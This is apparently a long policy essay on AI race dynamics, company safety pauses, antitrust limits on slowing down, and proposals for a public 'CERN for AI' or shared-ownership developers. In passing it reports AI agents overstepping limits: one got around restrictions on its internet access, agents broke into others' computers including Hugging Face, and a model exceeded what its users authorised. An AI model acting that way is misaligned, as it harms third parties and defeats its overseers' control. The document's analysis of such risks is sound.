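OpenAI stopped some of its work several times that summer and autumn. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused all training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Mills reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

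OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what its users authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI did not stop for long, since Gray Swan had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December.

Anthropic took smaller steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted security tests by outside contractors and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

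Meta is an ordinary company whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. He said it delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Google and xAI do not appear to have announced anything similar.

These pauses cost money, and OpenAI's seem to have been the longest and broadest. But OpenAI had caused the worst incident, and any sensible company would stop after its product had broken into other people's computers. If OpenAI had carried on and another break-in had followed, victims and state prosecutors could have used the first to show that the company knew of the danger. Fear of liability and concern for humanity would both have led to a pause, so the pause does not show which of them motivated OpenAI.

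OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But it may also have had commercial reasons, since the earlier incidents were still in the news and customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release, had any part in the decision.

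A company's behaviour is more revealing when it gives up money without the threat of a lawsuit. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it did not want the model used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints".

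But the institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's other military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system in that strike, but that such use would not have broken the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. Google, an ordinary company, also gave up Pentagon work when it decided in 2018 not to renew its drone-footage contract.

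### Would the same people have behaved this way anywhere?

Anthropic's founders were worried about safety before they chose the company's legal form, so they might have been just as careful running an ordinary company. Researchers and engineers who share their worries apply to work there, which makes the company even more careful, regardless of its charter. To separate the effect of the legal form from the effect of the people, one would have to compare companies with similar founders but different ownership structures.

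Google DeepMind comes closest to such a comparison. Its founders wanted a nonprofit-like structure for similar reasons but failed to get one, and the lab scores only slightly below OpenAI on the safety index. This suggests that the people running a lab may matter more than its legal form, although one case is not enough to establish that.

The companies' legal structures are also more mixed than the table of scores shows. xAI was founded as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but gave up that status in 2024. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit but has investors who expect a return. Inflection, another public benefit corporation, kept only 11 of its 30 promises to the White House, though Microsoft had hired away most of its staff by the time Wang and colleagues scored it.

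Five companies are too few to rule out chance. Even if legal form made no difference and the ranking were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places one time in ten. The three ratings also draw on many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI has gone further in one respect by letting four outside research groups examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But at least one group, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or trade secrets.

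## Does one careful developer help if its rivals do not slow down?

No matter how careful one AI developer is, a rival's system could still cause a catastrophe. A careful developer can prevent that only by changing what its rivals do or by getting so far ahead that they give up.

### A safe product against an unrestricted one

In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) concluded that, even under favourable conditions, a mission-driven developer could neither stop for-profit rivals by building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first nor minimise the use of their unrestricted products. His model assumes that AGI is dangerous, that a safe version is possible, and that donors will fund a developer that gives up some profit to sell it.

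In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, Gans considers a mission-driven lab competing with for-profit companies that can also develop AGI, though at considerable cost. The lab sells only a safe version of AGI. It wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, but its income has to cover its costs. Some customers will pay extra for an unrestricted version, and others don't care which they use.

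Before anyone has AGI, the careful lab, which would sell only a safe version, can best keep unrestricted AGI off the market by getting there first. A company that arrived second would have to compete with the safe version and might not recover its development costs. If it expected that, it would stay out, and nobody would sell unrestricted AGI. But the lab will probably lose the race, because the company has more to gain from winning and can spend more on trying. With the market to itself, the company could sell the safe version to most customers and charge more for the unrestricted one, while the lab would earn money only from the safe version.

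Once a company has an unrestricted product, competition from the lab can make things worse by leading more people to buy it. Suppose a customer thinks the unrestricted version is worth $20 more than the safe one. If the safe version costs $30, the company can charge her $50. If the lab then sells the safe version for $10, the company has to cut its price to $30 to keep her, and at that price it will also attract people who would not pay $50. If the lab charges $30 instead, the company can still charge $50.

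In the 2023 version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans argued that the lab had neither the incentive nor the ability to limit unrestricted AGI at this stage. In the published version, he concedes that the lab could limit it, but only at a prohibitive cost.

Much depends on what customers want. No customer in Gans's model prefers the safe version, but a bank might well pay more for an AI system that never acts without permission. With enough such customers, the lab could earn as much as the company and might win the race. Anthropic's revenue shows that a developer can publicly commit to safety and still make money. But Anthropic differs from the lab Gans describes because it took investors' money and sells some of the most capable models available.

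Gans also measures harm by how much people use unrestricted AGI. This suits the danger of misuse, which grows with the number of users. If the danger is that a system escapes human control, one badly made system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the lab would have to stop the company from building it at all. The model also has no government that can ban the unrestricted product. A lab that showed lawmakers a safe version was possible might help to get the unrestricted one banned. Gans concludes that the goal of lasting safety favours a global project run by governments.

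### How rivalry wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race, without customers, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

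Each team also has some enmity, e, towards the others, which measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and one team cuts its precautions by a percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by 1/μ points. Each of those points is worth s × e to the team, because it prefers its own success to a rival's by e, and the winner succeeds only with probability s. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a point of disaster risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

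s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lead every team to take fewer precautions.

The table shows the chance of a disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors when μ = 1, which means that the largest possible difference in skill matters exactly as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
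| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, except when the race depends mostly on skill and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

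*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A careful developer that slows down may therefore fall behind and find caution harder to keep up.

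The model exaggerates how final the race is. In it, each team chooses its precautions once, and the first AI settles everything. Real developers release several AI systems a year, and one that is second in March can lead in June. If they expect that to continue, they have less reason to gamble on any single launch.

### The developer that trusts only itself

A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals. A company that only wants money may regard a rival's victory as a lost market. A developer that believes it alone can be trusted with powerful AI will regard the same victory as a calamity for humanity, so its enmity is close to 1. If five teams with μ = 1 all came to think this way, and their enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, each would be so worried about what the others would do that it would halve its precautions, from 0.4 to 0.2.

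Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls a similar problem the Saviour's Trap. Two developers can each launch a system worth V to the winner at a cost of I, and a catastrophe would cost each of them D, whoever caused it. A developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability p and its rival's with a lower probability, q. If it expects the rival to launch whenever it waits, and the loser gets nothing, it will launch once V is more than

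(I − D × (p − q)) / p.

A developer that thinks its rival is less safe will launch sooner the more a catastrophe would cost it. Suppose launching costs $50 billion, a catastrophe would cost the developer $400 billion, and it puts its own chance of a safe launch at 90%. If it thought its rival equally safe, it would wait until the system was worth about $56 billion. If it put the rival's chance at 80%, it would launch once the system was worth about $11 billion. In that second case, if a catastrophe would cost it more than $500 billion, it would launch even a worthless system to get in before the rival.

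If the developer is right about both probabilities, and right that the rival would launch, going first cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. But each developer may believe that it is the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Each then rushes because it expects the other to rush.

### What a careful leader can do

Supporters of careful developers reply that a leader has influence that these models mostly leave out.

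A developer that is ahead of its rivals has time to spend on safety. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to complete safety. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3 if its enmity is 1 and 0.6 if its enmity is 0.5. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos when it felt it was ahead, which fits this pattern.

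A leader can also set norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, and California now requires large developers to have one. But a leader can weaken norms in the same way, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

Safety research can help everyone if the leader shares it, but rivals may use the extra safety to go faster, which would cancel some of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this loss using a model of three competing labs. If safety research became 25% more productive and no lab changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs in the model speed up, it falls only to 66%. On these figures, sharing the research is still clearly worthwhile.

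A developer working at the frontier can tell regulators which tests find real problems and which are easy to pass. It may also persuade rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too (described in UChicago Harris, 2026).

Gan's estimate of this effect is less encouraging. Each of the three labs in his model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the future profits of all three, but developing capable systems early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

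| What the three labs do | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute percentages. A real fall from 75% to 57% would still be a very large benefit. If the prize is smaller, however, rivals can speed up in response when one lab holds back slightly.

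A restrained lab that uses its lead to gain time also gives up the benefits of being ahead. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, its rivals would finish in about 20 months, while it would need 69. Long before it finished, it would have lost the lead that let it set norms, study the most advanced models and advise regulators with authority.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 offered a way out of this dilemma. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), two respondents named a clause of this kind when asked which good practices for AGI labs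 were missing from the survey's list.

The promise addresses enmity directly, because a team that intends to help the winner has little reason to cut corners to beat it. Tan similarly finds that developers wait longer before they launch if the loser receives a share of the prize money. As that share approaches half, the advantage of being first disappears.

But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was trustworthy and close enough to success. A developer caught in the Saviour's Trap would never find a rival that qualified. OpenAI also made the promise before it had outside investors, who would now lose a great deal if OpenAI kept it.

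### One more competitor

Founding a careful lab adds another competitor to the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more companies enter. Beyond a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would give up their chance of winning without protecting them from a rival's catastrophe.

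AI companies seem to have multiplied partly because their founders distrusted existing developers. In a 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk that somebody would probably build AI anyway, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Some of its researchers later left to found Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with it. Each new developer also made it more likely that one of them would misjudge the risk and launch by mistake, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

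It is harder to say what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have made it more careful, or they might only have made it faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a publicly funded developer that puts safety ahead of speed can lower the risk, partly because private companies respond with more caution. That developer moves slowly on purpose, which gives private companies a reason to slow down too. They have no such reason when a new lab has to match their models to pay its bills.

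### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI developers, including senior executives, said publicly that they might need help to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

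Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman, shaken by the attack OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

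Amodei went further in September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). That is the only one of the three steps a company can take without its rivals, and it does not require the company to slow down.

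Anthropic's prospectus left the company free to wait even if its rivals did not, and Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as safety requires, but neither statement commits the company to a pause. Under Anthropic's safety policy, any pause still depends partly on what competitors do, so Amodei's promise is most doubtful when rivals do not slow down, which is when one careful developer would matter most.

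Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising companies would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing no longer makes sense for either, and the leader may pause alone until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Public promises such as Amodei's could be valuable in that middle range, if rivals believe them.

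Tan is gloomier, concluding that a larger shared catastrophe does nothing to deter a launch. This is because Tan's developer assumes that if it waits, its rival will launch, so waiting does not avoid the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, so restraint by one can lead to restraint by the other.

Their companies can sustain restraint only if each can see what the other is doing. If a company can hide new capabilities before release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information is dangerous, but teams in its model choose once and never respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. In a long contest, companies can also use it to catch a rival that cheats. Frontier AI development looks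 more like the long contest, which is a reason to favour openness about unreleased models.

The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, although the accord's audits might make each one somewhat safer. Even if the audits led all three labs in his model to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4%.

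### What competition law allows

A developer can legally slow down on its own. Asking a rival to do the same is legally risky, because the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. An American society of engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that judges may not excuse an agreement to limit competition because competition is thought to be unsafe. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for the public's good would have to explain why their case was different.

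Competition law is strict because companies that agree to slow a technology down can harm the public, as carmakers did by leaving the air dirtier. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce smog, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

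Some cooperation is easier to defend. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, rather than treating them as automatically illegal. Developers could probably rely on the act to agree on how to test for dangerous behaviour. An agreement to do less research is much further from what the act was meant to encourage. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise competition concerns.

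Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan. A favourable answer would not stop states or customers from suing, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Congress could exempt such plans from antitrust law, but developers might use the exemption to protect their position. An agreement to halt frontier development would keep today's leaders ahead, and executives who met to discuss research could easily move on to prices. Gan thinks lawmakers should distinguish between agreements on research speed and agreements on prices or output, but he accepts that his model cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

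A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of this, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other. They may also lobby together for such a law, which is roughly what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. Unlike a voluntary pact, it would bind developers that refuse to sign, though an American law would not apply to developers in China.

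## Could powerful AI be built as a public scientific project?

A company that slows down can lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments could remove this pressure from the most dangerous steps in AI development by carrying them out in a public laboratory that sells nothing. Gans modelled the race to AGI and concluded in favour of a global project of this kind, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wanted one for years.

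### Setting the pace by what people understand

AI developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they often learn what else it can do, and how it misbehaves, only after they have trained it. Supporters of a scientific project want researchers to learn to predict these things before they build anything more powerful, much as engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it.

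Suppose researchers at a public project want to train a model ten times larger than their last one. They would first write down what they expect it to be able to do, and how they expect it to behave when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. If the predictions failed, they would not train a larger model until they could explain why. A second team would repeat the work independently, and reviewers with nothing to gain from success could refuse permission for the next step. A company could follow the same procedure, but it might lose months of sales each time a prediction failed.

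Waiting doesn't guarantee understanding, though. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in larger models, and researchers who studied only small ones would then miss it. Scientists also have their own reasons to hurry, as the physicists who stayed on the Manhattan Project showed. Giving reviewers the power to refuse is therefore at least as important as having no shareholders.

The careful route would also delay AI's benefits, and Hassabis thinks it might take a decade or two longer. The earlier example of a cancer cure valued each life at $100,000 and each year of faster progress at $1,000 billion. At the same value per life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost $800,000 billion. A ten-year delay would cost $10,000 billion, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would have to cut it by more than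 2.5 points. The case for waiting would be stronger if the calculation included future generations, and weaker if it included benefits other than the cancer cure.

### The laboratory Hassabis wanted

The delay Hassabis wanted would have held back fewer benefits than this suggests, because he would not have kept all AI in the laboratory. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* describes an interview with the journalist Cleo Abram in which he said he would have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold while scientists worked on general intelligence "in a kind of CERN-like effort". The public would have received new medicines and materials in the meantime. This is plausible for some problems, but AlphaFold depended on decades of biologists' data, and few fields have data as good.

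He gave two reasons why events turned out differently. First, language proved much easier for AI than expected. Researchers had thought they would need one to three more breakthroughs, but existing methods were enough. Second, OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and its success surprised even the people who made it. According to Financial Express, DeepMind had equivalent systems at the time. Once the public wanted chatbots, Google had to compete.

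At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. He said "I think so", and again described an international CERN for AI that would take the final steps towards AGI with the help of philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the West would be no use unless the world agreed on minimum standards. The writer Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), pointed out that this was an easy promise, since nobody expected the other companies to agree.

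Hassabis was running a commercial laboratory when he said this. He gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). The reshuffle followed delays to Google's models and several prominent departures (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026), so a general slowdown might have suited the company.

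Demis Hassabis's behaviour in the AI race has been mixed. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he reacted to ChatGPT's launch with "This is war", but also has a "gnawing feeling" that achieving AGI safely matters much more than the commercial contest. In January he said in an interview for *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that a retreat from open research was one of the things holding the field back. His own laboratory had joined that retreat by April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some of its more strategic papers for six months to protect its competitive position.

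None of this makes his proposal wrong. His account is useful evidence of the effects of commercial pressure, because he wanted to do something else and had more influence over the outcome than almost anyone.

### How CERN works

In 1953, twelve European states signed the treaty that created CERN, which had 25 members by 2025. Each member has one vote on the governing council, whatever its size. They pay according to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and the smallest members very little. Together they contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.5 billion.

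CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Researchers from outside the member states can join its experiments. In 1993, the laboratory gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which its staff had invented.

CERN also builds replication into its experiments. Two rival teams, each with thousands of scientists, designed separate general-purpose detectors for the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that collides protons at very high energy. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Physicists trusted the discovery much more because each team had made it with its own detector and analysis.

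### The safety review of the collider

Before CERN switched on the collider in 2008, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. A group of physicists had examined such dangers for CERN in 2003, and a second group of five updated that work in 2008.

The second group relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with energies as high as the collider's or far higher. Over the planet's lifetime, cosmic rays had caused at least 100,000 times as many collisions as the collider would, without destroying the Earth. This argument was incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Two physicists completed it by looking at white dwarfs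 and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Many of these stars have survived to a very old age, so the black holes can't be dangerous.

Four of the report's five authors worked at CERN, so the laboratory was to some extent judging its own machine. Five outside scientists, including a Nobel laureate, then checked and endorsed the report. Opponents sued in Hawaii, where a judge ruled that the court had no authority over the collider. CERN also has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, its host countries. Outsiders could read and dispute the argument, but they had little chance of getting a court to stop the experiment.

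Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford raised the subtler problem that a safety argument can itself be mistaken. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Having more than one independent argument, as CERN did, reduces this risk because all of them would have to be wrong.

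The collider broke down nine days after it started, for a reason unrelated to black holes. A faulty electrical joint between two magnets let tonnes of helium escape and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was hurt. CERN took 14 months to restart the machine and then ran it at about half its design energy. It raised the energy close to the full level only in 2015, after a two-year shutdown in which engineers reinforced more than 10,000 joints. The engineers kept the energy lower until they had understood and fixed the fault, which is close to what supporters of scientific AI want. CERN was this cautious even though Fermilab, an American laboratory with an older collider, was also looking for the Higgs boson and said in 2009 that it had a good chance of finding it first.

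### What would carry over to AI

Gradual steps, duplicate teams and outside review would carry over well to an AI project, but the cosmic-ray argument would not, because no system far more capable than people has ever occurred naturally. Without that natural safety record, reviewers would have to reason from tests of weaker systems. A CERN for AI would therefore have to accept much weaker safety arguments than CERN had, or wait much longer.

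A public AI project could in principle share costs among its members as CERN does, but the costs would be far larger. OpenAI's commitments for computing power in 2026 alone are more than thirty times what CERN's members pay in a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has estimated that a CERN for AI would need roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Governments could afford that, but they would have to persuade taxpayers to fund work that companies already do with private money.

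Open publication is the hardest feature of public science to reproduce in an AI project. Publishing a measurement of the Higgs boson does little harm, but a thief could copy a powerful model's weights onto a few disks and remove its safeguards. The project could publish its safety methods and keep the weights secret. Outsiders then couldn't replicate its main results, so it would have to let a second team check them inside its secure buildings. Even then, researchers from every member state would want access, and some of their governments would be tempted to spy.

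Powerful AI is also worth a great deal of money and useful in war. CERN's members could promise to do no military work because nobody expected its discoveries to lead to weapons. The United States and China seem unlikely to make the same promise about AI, or to keep it during a war. Politics has affected even CERN, whose research has no military purpose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council decided to end cooperation with Russia when the agreement expired in November 2024.

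### Four ways to organise the work

Some Americans instead want a Manhattan Project for AI, run or directed by the US government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have suggested learning from Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members bought shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States started with about 61% of the votes and gave up its majority as the organisation grew. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit within a year, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined.

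In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed a fourth arrangement, called open global investment. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them.

| | CERN | Manhattan Project | Intelsat | Open global investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | No sales to chase; reviewers could have a veto | Depends on how much the government fears a rival | Members want a return | Depends on the host government's rules |
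| Speed | Slow, and needs a treaty | Fast once funded | Needs a treaty, but a few countries can start | Fast, since the companies exist |
| Who pays | Member states | One state | Member states, as investors | Mostly private investors |
| Secrecy | Hard to keep | Easiest to keep | Hard to keep | Depends on each company's security |
| Who has power | Member states, with equal votes | One government | The largest investors, mainly states | Shareholders, managers and the host government |
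| Feasibility in 2026 | Low | Moderate, higher in a crisis | Low | High |

A national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be the best at keeping secrets but the worst at sharing power. The original was so secret that Harry Truman did not learn about it until he became president. A national project could also alarm other states. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not wait for America to gain a decisive advantage and might sabotage the project. Still, a single government could order its own project to slow down, which no government can easily do to a project with a dozen members.

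Intelsat is a better match for a technology with commercial value, because its members received both a service and a profit. But satellites could not escape their operators' control. Members of an AI consortium would have the same financial reason to hurry as a company's shareholders, and the largest member would probably insist on control, as the United States did at first in Intelsat. The Soviet Union and its allies also built a rival network. Under any of these models, rival AI projects could continue unless governments agreed to forbid them.

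### Bostrom's case for companies

Bostrom starts from what is politically possible. Current AI companies and their host governments would have to accept any new arrangement, and he expects them to resist one that takes the work away from the companies. Negotiating a treaty for a new organisation could take years, which may be too long if AGI is close. Companies already have staff, computers and investors, so his model wouldn't need a huge public budget.

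In Bostrom's fullest example, one publicly traded American company develops AGI. Anyone can buy its basic shares, which carry one vote each. Other shares carry ten or a thousand votes, and the company might sell them only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, or reserve some for founders. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for each country. The American government could still forbid a dangerous product or halt development until the company met safety standards. He also allows for a version with several companies and doesn't choose between the two.

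Bostrom argues that ordinary property law is more reliable than a treaty written for the occasion. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed to cooperate on atomic energy, and they later agreed to continue after the war. But Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. The American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Bostrom concedes that governments have seized or frozen foreign assets during security crises. He would spread data centres across several countries to make this harder.

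He also thinks wide ownership would reduce conflict. Countries with a stake in the leading company would share its profits and have some say in its decisions, so they would have slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it. If a government tried to seize the company, powerful people in many countries would defend it because they would lose money. Dangerous decisions would need the consent of both the company and its host government, whereas in a state project they would need only the government's.

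Finally, Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, had equal shares in a national project and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits could spread the benefits further.

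The Gini comparison is weaker than it looks because it equates owning shares with having power. Anthropic's listing in November brought the industry closer to Bostrom's model by letting the public buy shares. The company also used two devices he had suggested, several classes of shares and the public benefit form. But the founders kept a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, so control is now less widely shared than profits.

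Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objects that Bostrom's model would reward people for endangering everyone. He says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he thought another AI company would add to the risk. The company was worth about $1,750 billion at its listing. Under the model, founders and early investors would keep such gains, and governments would promise to protect those gains. Bostrom replies that society does not normally confiscate money from people who followed the rules of their time, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily.

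Other critics doubt that investors could rely on such promises, since China restricts foreign ownership and an American government might seize a company vital to national security. Bostrom answers that this makes his model less likely to happen but no less desirable. The critics also complain that the model changes little and would not stop misuse or an AI that escaped control. Bostrom says governments can add rules to address both, but accepts that a pause would need a different proposal.

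Bostrom's model has a serious limitation for anyone who thinks a pause may be necessary. Wide ownership protects the company by giving influential people a financial reason to defend it, but they would also lose money if a government halted development. Pension funds in dozens of countries might lobby against a delay. The model is the easiest of the four to carry out because it leaves the commercial pressure in place, but its safety depends almost entirely on regulation that did not yet exist in 2026.

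### One project or several?

A single project would have nobody to race against if governments banned other projects. It would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. If the five developers in the earlier example merged into one project with the same 10% error rate, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to 10%. If a second, fully independent team also had to approve the launch, the chance would fall to 1%.

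But whoever controlled the world's only powerful AI would face no rival strong enough to resist them. Several projects can check each other's claims, and if one becomes reckless, its staff and customers can go elsewhere. A single project might be better guarded against spies, but a successful theft would give them all of the work at once.

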